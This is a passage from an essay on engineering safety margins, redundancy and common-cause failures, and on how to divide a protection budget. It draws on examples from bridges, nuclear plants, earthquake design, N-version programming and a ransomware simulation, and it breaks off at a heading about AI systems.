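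The size of the loss matters much more. Suppose an attack still gains the attacker 25 units but costs the defender 33. At a standard deviation of 4, the best number of defenses for a defender who must choose once jumps from 0 to 16. At a standard deviation of 8, the jump comes when an attack costs about 53 units, and the defender then blocks 23 of the 25 threats. An owner who underestimates the loss by a quarter could conclude that no protection is worthwhile when it would be best to block most of the threats. Böhme and Moore note that their model ignores the costs of insecurity to everyone else, and those costs could easily be large enough to change the answer.

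Now suppose one successful attack destroys the asset, which earns 50 units a year and would be lost almost immediately without protection. The best numbers of defenses at the four levels of uncertainty are about 11, 12, 16 and 18. Greater uncertainty now calls for more protection at every step, whereas it called for less when losses were recoverable. The option to respond later doesn't lower these numbers, because after the first attack the owner has nothing left to protect. The low starting points of 9, 7 and 3 were right only because the asset could survive attacks and the owner could learn from them. Barth and colleagues acknowledge the same limit to their result, since a catastrophic attack leaves no "next round" in which to use the lesson.

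Bier's advice to leave some sites undefended holds only for sites whose loss the defender could bear. Hardening one site can displace an attacker to another whether or not the loss there would be recoverable, but this is more dangerous when the attacker moves from a minor site to an irreplaceable one.

Undetected attacks also undermine waiting. If data thieves leave no trace, the owner loses 25 units a year without learning which defense to add, so monitoring has to come before any plan to learn from failure.

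If the first failure would be final, the owner has to learn another way, such as by hiring testers to attack the system harmlessly. In the example with a standard deviation of 4, the owner who blocks 16 threats can expect to earn about 19 units a year after paying for defenses and allowing for the chance of losing the asset. If testers could find every profitable attack in advance, the owner would need only 10 or 11 defenses on average and could expect to earn about 34. Testing would therefore be worth up to 15 units a year, more than half the cost of the 16 defenses. Real testers miss some weaknesses, which reduces this value but seldom eliminates it. Small failures can also serve as tests, as the erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings should have before the *Challenger* disaster.

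### Requiring everyone to spend a minimum

The discussion so far has assumed that one defender controls the whole budget. When each site has its own owner, Bier finds that the owners together spend too much. An owner who adds protection diverts attacks to the neighbors, who add protection in turn, so much of the spending only shifts risk from one site to another. A recent simulation gives nearly the opposite result, that owners left to themselves spend too little.

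In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers, using data on real companies and attacks to set the starting values. A company's security is its chance of stopping an attack, which starts at 28 percent on average and falls if the company stops spending. In each round, a company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Each ransomware group then approaches 100 companies at random and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford to. If an attack succeeds, the victim pays both the ransom and the cost of recovery.

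Without a required minimum for security spending, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. Most of them spent nothing on security in the early rounds, and attackers used the ransoms from those rounds to pay for attacks on everyone else. Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every company to spend a fixed share of its resources on security in each round.

| Required minimum | Result for the companies |
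|---|---|
| None | Lost everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| 1 percent | Lost everything, mostly to security spending |
| 2 percent | Kept a sizable share of their wealth, and attacks soon stopped |

The companies spent less on security in total under the 2 percent rule than under the 1 percent rule. At 1 percent, the ransomware groups could survive by attacking small, poorly protected companies for about 700 rounds while the others kept paying for defenses. At 2 percent, average security rose above 70 percent within about ten rounds, before the groups had built up enough money to attack well-defended companies. Higher minimums also stopped the attacks, but made the companies spend more than they needed to. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference because it didn't make attacks less profitable.

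The 2 percent figure is not a reliable guide for a real regulator. Real companies spend about 1 percent on security and have not lost everything. The main simulations leave out economic growth, and when Hastings and Sethumadhavan added growth of 1 percent or more per round, the simulated companies' wealth grew faster than ransoms reduced it, even with no security. These companies' supposedly perfect decisions are also based on planning only one round ahead, so part of the rule's benefit may come from correcting shortsightedness.

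Bier's basic model assumes there is always one attack, so protecting one site can only move the attack elsewhere. The simulation's result differs because its attackers need income, and an attack on a weak company helps pay for the next one. A minimum standard is therefore most valuable against opponents who depend on money from their victims, such as ransomware groups. Against an opponent who will strike once regardless of profit, the same standard could require spending on sites that a central planner would rightly leave undefended.

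## What excess strength costs, and when a planned weak point is better

In the ransomware simulation, required minimums above 2 percent also stopped the attacks, but the companies gained nothing from the extra spending. Unneeded strength always takes money and time that could have gone to other protections. AI researchers call the corresponding loss of performance, money or time a "safety tax". Excess strength can also make a system more dangerous by putting more load on other parts or adding new ways to fail.

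Suppose that a rope of even thickness has to lift 10 tonnes from the bottom of a mine shaft 2 kilometers deep, and that the same rope would break under its own weight if it were 20 kilometers long. The rope in the shaft can then bear ten times its own weight. If it weighs w tonnes, its safety factor is

n = 10w / (10 + w)

A safety factor of 2 requires 2.5 tonnes of rope, a factor of 4 requires 6.7 tonnes, and a factor of 8 requires 40. No rope of this kind can reach a factor of 10, because each tonne of steel added to the rope also adds a tonne to the load. The tower at the top of the shaft has to hold 12.5 tonnes with the weakest of these ropes and 50 with the strongest, so a thicker rope on an old tower could make the hoist less safe.

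Added parts can also introduce new failure modes. In the 1840s, British engineers built railway bridges from cast-iron beams joined end to end, with wrought-iron ties as a reserve. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that the ties compressed and bent the beams they were supposed to help. The longest bridge of this type, over the River Dee, collapsed in 1847 when its beams buckled sideways.

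### Nuclear plants

Critics of excessive caution often point to nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 US plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design.

Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. A government database from the period listed the growing number of safety rules as a cause, but also constant redesign, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. It did not show how much each contributed.

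Eash-Gates and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of that rise to safety inspectors and safety procedures interfering with work on site, roughly another 30 percent to changes from research and development, and the remaining 40 percent or so to workers getting less done for other reasons, such as missing tools and materials.

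The share due to safety is probably higher than 30 percent, because safety was also one of the aims of the redesign. Engineers separated the building's steel shell from its concrete wall so that air could flow between them, which made emergency cooling less dependent on operators. The two layers no longer supported each other, so they had to be thicker. The steel shell became five times as thick, which raised the building's cost more than any other change after 1987.

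None of these percentages applies to a whole plant, since the materials and labor for the containment building made up only 3 to 4 percent of plant costs in 1976 and 1987. They also don't show that the plants were safer than they needed to be, because Eash-Gates and colleagues measured only the added cost and didn't compare it with any accidents it prevented.

### How cautious assumptions multiply

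A designer can overbuild by a large amount without ever deciding to. Suppose that a load is the product of five independent quantities, each lognormal with the same spread s. To be careful, the designer sets each one at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the center. On a logarithmic scale the five excesses add up to 5 × 1.645·s. But independent quantities are seldom all high at once, so the standard deviation of their sum is only √5·s. The design load is therefore

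(5 × 1.645·s) / (√5·s) = 3.68

standard deviations above the center, near the 99.99th percentile. The designer may have meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of a higher load, but the real chance is about 1 in 8,500.

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Chance that the true product is higher | Estimate ÷ true 95th percentile, for s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1.3 |
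| 3 | 1 in 460 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 29 |

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this effect "creeping safety". The designer should set each of five inputs at about its 77th percentile to put their product at its 95th. The effect is weaker when the inputs tend to rise and fall together, and it disappears if they always do. An analyst can avoid the problem by simulating all the inputs at once. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, writes that researchers had begun to use such simulations more often partly because they were concerned about hidden caution.

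### Distorted priorities

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticized how US agencies estimated cancer risk from chemicals, and argued that multiplying cautious assumptions together can increase total risk. The Environmental Protection Agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that someone spent a lifetime at the most polluted spot, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. If an estimate is the product of five factors and each is set at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, three assumptions with two options each produced a highest estimate 35,000 times the lowest.

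Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly object that the estimates exaggerate some risks more than others, so regulators may rank the dangers incorrectly. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the estimate for A is twice the true risk and the estimate for B is ten times the true risk. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A.

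The same error can misdirect a protection budget. Suppose A and B are two failure modes and, as in the four-mode system, a mode that gets a share r of the budget causes a loss of 1/r − 1. The best plan under the true chances gives A 59 percent of the budget, and the expected loss is 0.94. A plan based on the exaggerated estimates gives A only 39 percent, which raises the expected loss to 1.26. The owner would have done better to ignore the estimates and split the budget equally, for an expected loss of 1.00.

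Nichols and Zeckhauser's real example is less conclusive. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline, and critics objected that refiners would use more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the danger of benzene from data on workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the ordinary level, assuming that risk was proportional to dose. For lead it counted only effects documented near current levels. The estimate for benzene from service stations was still under four cases a year, compared with possibly 5,000 deaths a year from lead, so the uneven caution didn't change the decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite a review in which cancer rules cost much more per life saved than safety rules. The difference fits their argument, but it could also reflect a particular fear of cancer.

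They recommend basing decisions on the expected value of the risk. If there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance that it causes ten, the expected value is 1.9 cancers per 100,000. When the inputs are independent, the product of their averages equals the average of their product, so multiplying averages does not build up a bias.

One defense of cautious estimates is that caution is a deliberate choice between two kinds of error. According to a volume by the US National Academies, caution favors overestimating a risk over underestimating it, but does not address how much money society should spend to save a life. Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* warned against hasty changes when the EPA began to lower some of its estimates. This defense justifies some caution, but not different amounts of caution for different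 dangers.

The other reply is that the surplus may be needed for failure modes missing from the list. In the example with five inputs and s = 0.3, the design load is 3.9 times the true 95th percentile, enough to cover an overlooked effect that triples the load. But the surplus depends on how many inputs the calculation has. It is a factor of 1.3 for a part with two inputs and 29 for a part with ten, although an overlooked danger is not necessarily worse for the second part. If designers instead use average values for the inputs and then add one stated margin for the unknown, they can choose its size and reviewers can see it.

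### Margins trimmed after success

Engineers can also remove a hidden reserve without noticing. In *On the edge of structural code development*, Teichgräber (2024) studies "hidden safeties", the reserves inside the simplified load models of building codes. When an engineer replaces a simple model with a more accurate one, the uncertainty falls, which makes the building safer, but the hidden reserve may disappear. A code that allows the better model may therefore need a larger stated factor to keep buildings as safe as before.

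People are also tempted to cut the stated factor when it has a good record. Teichgräber gives the example of reinforcing steel in Britain, where the safety factor had been 2.0. Steel was scarce in 1939, so the British Standards Institution lowered the factor to 1.8 for parts under a straight pull and 1.6 for parts that bend. After the war, engineers judged these values acceptable and settled on 1.7 for both.

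They may have been right, but a good record is weak evidence for such a cut. Suppose these factors were ratios of median strength to median load, with a combined spread of 0.2. Lowering the factor from 2.0 to 1.7 would then raise the chance of failure from about 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 250. Yet if engineers built a hundred structures to the lower factor, there would still be a two in three chance that none failed.

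The best-known evidence about trimming excess strength comes from bridges. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents and noticed that some of the most prominent involved established types of bridge that engineers had gradually made longer or more slender.

| Year | Bridge | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Sideways buckling of cast-iron beams |
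| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Wind much stronger than the design allowed for |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Buckling of members in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Oscillation in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Buckling of steel plates with slight flaws and welding stresses |

According to Brady's account of the study, the designers had made their bridges as strong as accepted methods required. In each case, an effect that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in large ones. Engineers had forgotten the limits of their methods, and eventually one of them, in Sibly and Walker's words, "simply extended the design method once too often".

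The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge left out a reserve of stiffness whose purpose had been forgotten. Wind had destroyed suspension bridges in the early 19th century, so John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, and his contemporaries stiffened their decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and its span was more than twice as long relative to its width. Several similar bridges had already moved in the wind. Tacoma Narrows collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour, although investigators found that its design followed accepted practice at the time.

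These failures also came about 30 years apart. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, used the interval to predict another around 2000. He thought it would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. In American Scientist (2004), he conceded that no completed bridge of this type had collapsed. He instead counted two footbridges as the predicted failure, London's Millennium Bridge and the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which had swayed so badly under pedestrians that the authorities closed them. After a bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range", but he later excluded that collapse because undersized connecting plates had caused it.

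A prediction this flexible is hard to prove wrong, and Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion. The pattern also leaves out every type of bridge that engineers enlarged without a collapse, so it can't show how risky enlargement usually is. The case histories better support the narrower claim that a long record of success gives little evidence about the safety of a bridge much larger or lighter than those in the record.

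Some failures may be a sign of sensible spending. In an article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), Petroski mentions the view that if no structure ever failed, engineers would be wasting resources on caution. In Alexander's model of bones, too, the best safety factor allows occasional breaks. But the model assumes that someone has estimated the harm a break would do, and at Tacoma Narrows no one had weighed leaving out stiffening against the danger from wind.

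### Choosing the place of failure

A designer who can't predict which part of a system will fail can sometimes choose the part by making it weaker than the rest. An electrical fuse melts before the current can overheat the wires in a wall. If a machine's blade jams, the shear pin connecting it to the motor snaps before the gears do.

Suppose the smith's winch has a chain of a hundred links, each able to bear about ten times the usual load. The strength of the links varies by 12 percent, and the load has the heavy tail described earlier, so the chance that it exceeds n times the usual load is 1/n³. The chain would break about once in 400 lifts. The smith then adds a clutch that slips at about five times the usual load, also with a variation of 12 percent. About once in 120 lifts, the clutch slips and the crate stays on the ground. The chain now breaks less than once in 100,000 lifts, because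 it breaks only when a link is weaker than the clutch. Without the clutch, the links would have to be more than six times as strong for the chain to break this rarely.

The clutch limits the load on every other part, as a muscle limits the load on its tendon. The smith no longer needs to know how heavy the worst crate might be, only how much the strengths of the clutch and the links can vary, and tests can measure that. The drawback is that the winch can't make some lifts that the chain could have held.

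Engineers in New Zealand developed the idea of a planned weak point for earthquakes in the 1970s and called it "capacity design". When a strong earthquake shakes a concrete frame, some of its steel reinforcement will yield, or stretch permanently. If the columns of one story yield at both top and bottom, the story can fold and bring down everything above it. If the beams yield instead, the columns stay up and the damage spreads across many beams. Reinforcement can stretch a long way before it breaks, so a well-detailed beam keeps carrying load and absorbs energy as it bends.

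Paulay, in *Seismic Design in Reinforced Concrete*, compares such a frame to a chain with weak and strong links that the designer has chosen. In simplified form, the rule is

strength of the strong link ≥ ω × φ × intended strength of the weak link

The overstrength factor φ allows for weak links that turn out stronger than intended, since steel hardens as it stretches and builders often put in more than the calculation requires. The steel and its hardening typically account for a factor of 1.25 to 1.60. The factor ω, which ranges from 1.3 to 1.9 for columns, allows for forces that shift around the frame as it shakes. Together, the two factors make the columns roughly 1.6 to 3 times as strong as the beams' intended strength would require.

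A planned weak point can greatly reduce the strength a structure needs. According to Moehle and Hooper's *Seismic Design of Reinforced Concrete Special Moment Frames*, US rules allow designers to design such frames for as little as one-eighth of the force that would act if nothing yielded. But the plan has to include every part that moves with the frame. In many buildings of the 1990s, only some frames were meant to resist earthquakes, and the others just held up the floors. Some of the frames that only held up floors performed badly in the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, and the rules for them became stricter.

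### How extra strength can defeat the plan

Priestley, in *Performance Based Seismic Design*, writes that engineers came to see the distribution of strength through a building as more important than the total. Adding the same strength to every part can spoil that distribution. Suppose a frame's beams have an intended strength of 10 units and its columns 20, and the owner adds 10 units to each to make the building safer. With an overstrength factor of 1.6, the beams, now at 20, might reach 32 in an earthquake. The columns have only 30, so they could yield first.

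If the owner instead makes the beams and columns 50% stronger, the beams have 15 units and the columns 30, so the beams still yield first. But the beams can now pass on 24 units of force instead of 16, and any part the owner didn't strengthen has to bear it. Paulay warns that unnecessarily strong beams require stronger columns, which may require excessive foundations. Someone who replaces a blown fuse with a thicker one makes the same mistake, because the wires in the wall can't safely carry any more current than before.

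The order in which parts fail can also change unintentionally. Some reinforcing steel gains strength with age after it has yielded. *Developments in the seismic design of reinforced concrete frames in New Zealand* warns that beams damaged in one earthquake could therefore be stronger than the columns in the next. Inspectors of a system with a planned weak point have to check that the weak part is still weak enough.

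A planned weak point can be expensive to repair even when it works. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, engineers found that frames with weak beams and strong columns had survived without collapse, but repairing so many damaged places often cost too much. Priestley reports that buildings with structural walls, which yield in fewer places, were cheaper to repair. *Design of the Linked Column Frame Structural System* (Fussell, Dusicka and colleagues, 2020) describes a steel frame with bolted links between closely spaced pairs of columns. The links are meant to yield, with the aim of limiting damage and letting people return quickly.

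### When no part can fail harmlessly

A planned weak point works only if people can do without the part when it fails. If the weak point in a winch breaks under a heavy crate, the crate can stay on the ground, but a passenger hoist can't drop its car halfway up the shaft. A fuse that protects a workshop would endanger a patient if it cut the power to a ventilator. Fuses are also a poor way to protect anything an attacker would like to stop, because the attacker can overload them on purpose.

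The material also matters, because a weak link made of cast iron would crack with little warning and drop its load, whereas a steel beam sags and holds. A weak point protects only against overloads that pass through it, so it would not have helped the Shuttle's cold O-rings.

If no part can fail harmlessly, the designer can go back to dividing strength among all the parts, or try to make a failure harmless by adding a backup to catch the load, such as a slack second chain beside the first.

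## Adding a layer or strengthening the ones already there

A slack second chain catches the crate whichever link of the first chain breaks, so the smith can add the second chain without knowing where the weak link is. Using several such layers is called defense in depth, and nuclear plants are the standard example. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how diesel generators start if a plant loses outside power, emergency pumps replace the cooling water if a pipe breaks, and another pump stands ready in case one of those pumps fails.

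No layer is perfectly reliable. The psychologist James Reason compared layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are weaknesses. Some holes come from mistakes operators make on the day, and others from decisions by designers and managers that may go unnoticed for years. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. The comparison explains why even a slice full of holes can help, but not how often the holes will line up, which depends mostly on whether they have the same origin.

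### What a second layer can catch

Suppose a crate hangs from a single link with the smith's usual safety factor of 2.1 and spread of 0.2, so that the link breaks about once in 10,000 lifts. The smith has enough steel for one more such link. If he uses the steel to thicken the existing link, the factor rises to 4.2 and, under the lognormal curve, the chance of a break falls below one in a trillion. If he hangs a second link beside the first as a backup, drops become only about 15 times rarer, because an unusually heavy crate pulls on both.

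Suppose that any link, however thick, also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of snapping at a brittle weld on each lift. The thick link then drops the crate about once in 1,000 lifts, while two ordinary links from different suppliers drop it about once in 125,000.

Extra strength is therefore the better choice against ordinary overloads, and a second layer is better against failures that strength doesn't prevent, including those no one has listed. Hansson defends the use of several barriers around Sweden's nuclear waste on these grounds.

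### The limit set by common causes

If two layers each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. A third such layer would make that one in a million. The political scientist Martin Landau based a classic defense of redundancy on this arithmetic. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) quotes his claim that the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases.

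In practice, layers often fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 because it had flown into volcanic ash. The engines restarted once the airplane descended out of the cloud. In 1996 a guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup computer was identical and shut down too, and the rocket broke up.

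Let p be the chance that a layer fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting every layer. The chance that all N layers fail is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)·p)^N

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two layers fail together with a chance of 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 930.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
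|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The first term doesn't depend on N, so no number of layers can bring the chance below 1 in 1,000. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025), the NASA engineer Harry Jones gives a tenth as the typical share and concludes that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

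The limit is less strict if a cause that disables two units often leaves some members of a larger group working. *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017) uses nuclear industry records to calculate the risk for a spacecraft with up to eight communication lines. In those records, events that disable both units of a pair make up 6.9 percent of failures, while events that disable all eight units of a larger group make up 0.4 percent. If a single line fails once in 1,000 missions, all lines fail once in 14,300 missions with two lines, once in 24,300 with three and once in 233,200 with eight.

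Harden concludes that each line after the fourth improves reliability by less than 1 percent, but he measures every gain against the risk with a single line. Going from four lines to eight removes 83 percent of the risk that remains with four, which could be worth the added weight if a failure would be disastrous.

### Comparing the options

An owner who already has two layers, with the chances used above, can spend more money in several ways.

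| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 930 |
| Halve one layer's separate failures | 1 in 960 |
| Add a third layer exposed to the common cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halve the common cause | 1 in 1,700 |
| Halve both layers' failures from every cause | 1 in 1,900 |
| Add an independent layer that fails half the time | 1 in 1,900 |
| Add an independent layer that fails once in 100 uses | 1 in 93,000 |

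A poor layer that doesn't share the common cause is worth far more than a good one that does.

A simple rule shows when to work on the common cause. Call its chance c, and call each layer's chance of failing separately q, so that both layers fail with a chance of about c + q². A third layer exposed to the same cause can remove at most q², and halving one layer's separate failures removes half of that. Reducing the common cause by a fraction f removes f·c. For the same money, it is therefore the best of these three when

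f > q² / c

In the example, q²/c is 0.08, so reducing the common cause by more than 8 percent is a better purchase than adding a third layer at the same price.

When layers are unreliable, however, adding another helps more than removing common causes of failure. If each layer fails 30 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, two layers fail together about 10 percent of the time. Adding a third layer reduces this to 5 percent, while eliminating the common cause reduces it only to 7 percent. Owners of systems with unreliable layers should add layers first, then work on common causes as the layers improve.

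The choice between strengthening and adding also depends on how fast the price of reliability rises. Jones's *High Reliability at Minimum Cost* assumes that a design's price is proportional to 1/(failure rate)^*a*, where *a* measures how difficult improvement is. Suppose *a* is 1, so that halving the failure rate doubles the price. To match the benefit of a second layer, which would double the price, an owner with one layer would have to make it fail one-ninth as often, at nine times the price. But an owner with two layers can match the benefit of a third by making both fail 7 percent less often. That raises the total price by less than 8 percent, whereas a third layer would raise it by 50 percent. The improvement also has to reduce failures from the common cause, however. Thicker walls around two generators don't help if their shared fuel supply runs out.

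Against an attacker, the best way to divide resources between two layers can differ greatly from the best way to divide them along a chain. Atkinson and Kress (2023), in *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, model an intruder who has to get through an outer and an inner layer of a computer network without being caught. An equal split is best if the defender is equally effective at both layers, relative to the intruder. If the intruder has the advantage at the outer layer, the defender should move resources to the inner layer, whereas in a chain the weakest part should usually be strengthened first.

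In one of their cases, the intruder's effectiveness relative to the defender's is five times as high at the outer layer as at the inner one, and the defender does best by abandoning the outer layer. The intruder then succeeds 20 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent under an equal split between the layers. That gain is small given the added risk that, without the outer layer, an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in the inner one would face no other defense.

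### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running two of them doesn't protect against a programming error. In N-version programming, programmers independently write their own versions of the program, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. This works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition in the 1980s. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

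Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests more than one program failed, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those inputs, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall.

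Some mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

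Diversity still helped. According to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a single version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while three versions voting together failed on 0.004 percent, about 18 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, three voting together would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single version.

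Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the problem too small to allow much diversity, and argued that failures can be independent if the developers follow strict rules. In their own experiment, six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

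Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities confirmed that the programs did not fail independently, but voting still made failures about 30 times rarer.

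Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on whether versions fail independently. They concluded only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by multiplying failure rates, not that the method is useless. Almost none of the experiments addressed whether the money for extra versions would do more good if spent on testing. That question matters again now that AI can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Price used to be a major objection to the method, but cheaper versions can still share mistakes.

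### How another layer can reduce safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

One danger is that extra parts bring hidden interactions. Every new guard, for instance, might secretly work for terrorists. Downer illustrates the problem with an imaginary airplane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the airplane. The airplane is lost on 2.8 percent of flights with two engines and on 3.9 percent with four. Boeing argued in the same way, with very different figures, that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would be with four.

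A safety device can also cause an accident. Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan, had zirconium liners to protect parts at the bottom of the reactor vessel if fuel melted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents: Fermi Unit 1*, two liners came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing two fuel elements to overheat and partly melt.

Sagan is also concerned that people take less care when they think someone else is checking. Donald Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests that this helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, in which switches were apparently upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. The example is suggestive, but a smaller group might have missed the switches too.

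Finally, people may respond to a new safeguard by taking more risks, as drivers did with better brakes. In the two-layer example, this would cancel the second layer's entire benefit only if operators ran the system hard enough to make each layer fail six or seven times as often. Smaller changes would cancel part of it. Norman adds that conscientious workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors.

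Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's calculations depend on an assumption about how much guards shirk. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering each guard's effectiveness by 15 or 5 percent of its current value for each guard added. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force.

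| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15 percent | Each loses 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data showed which column was closest to the truth. Bunn considers the first column implausible because many sites employ large forces, and he notes that adding guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight, and could also assign two people to every critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. Mock attacks could supply some of the missing data, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

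Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* partly supported Sagan, finding that infiltration could make a growing guard force less effective. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, but risk-taking didn't reduce security by itself. Part of the result follows from the assumption that the site didn't get better at supervising guards as it hired more of them.

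Sagan's warning applies most strongly to layers made of people, who know about one another, and to devices that can do damage when they fail. A slack chain has neither problem. Before adding a layer of either kind, the owner should count the failures it might cause as well as those it would catch.

### Checking whether layers are independent

Two layers can fail together even if they have different names, budgets and managers. Most of the cases below come from Downer and from Knight and Leveson.

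| What the layers share | How it can defeat them | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Students at two distant universities made the same mistakes in geometry | Which parts did each team find hardest? |
| Data | Two altimeters that both measure air pressure can both be misled by it | Could one wrong reading mislead both layers? |
| Suppliers and maintenance | The same workers left the oil seals off all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 | Who made, installed and last serviced each layer? |
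| Tests | Two layers that pass the same tests can keep the same untested faults | Has each layer faced tests that the other's designers didn't see? |
| Assumptions | A 20-pound swan can stop every engine built to withstand 4-pound birds | What do all the designers regard as impossible? |
| Location | Shrapnel from one engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 in 1989 | Could one fire, flood or explosion reach both? |

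A backup that differs from the original in one respect can still share its other weaknesses. Jones's *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (2016) distinguishes a single event that hits several units from a flaw that makes them fail in the same way, perhaps at different times. A spare pump in a distant warehouse survives a fire at the plant, but if it has the same design flaw as the original, it will fail the same way.

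A backup that seldom operates can already be broken when it is needed. In 1995 US regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because its backup part could fail without anyone noticing. The device that switches to a backup needs the same scrutiny, because both layers can be useless if it fails.

Where records exist, the owner can measure independence by collecting cases that got past the first layer and trying them on the second, since waiting for both layers to fail in ordinary use takes too long. With the chances used in this section, an independent second layer would miss about one such case in 100, and one that shares a tenth of its failures with the first would miss about one in nine. Out of 40 cases, the independent layer would miss 0.4 on average and the other about 4. The cases should come from as many different causes as possible, because 40 versions of the same trick test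 only one weakness.

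## What a margin means for an AI system and how large it can be made

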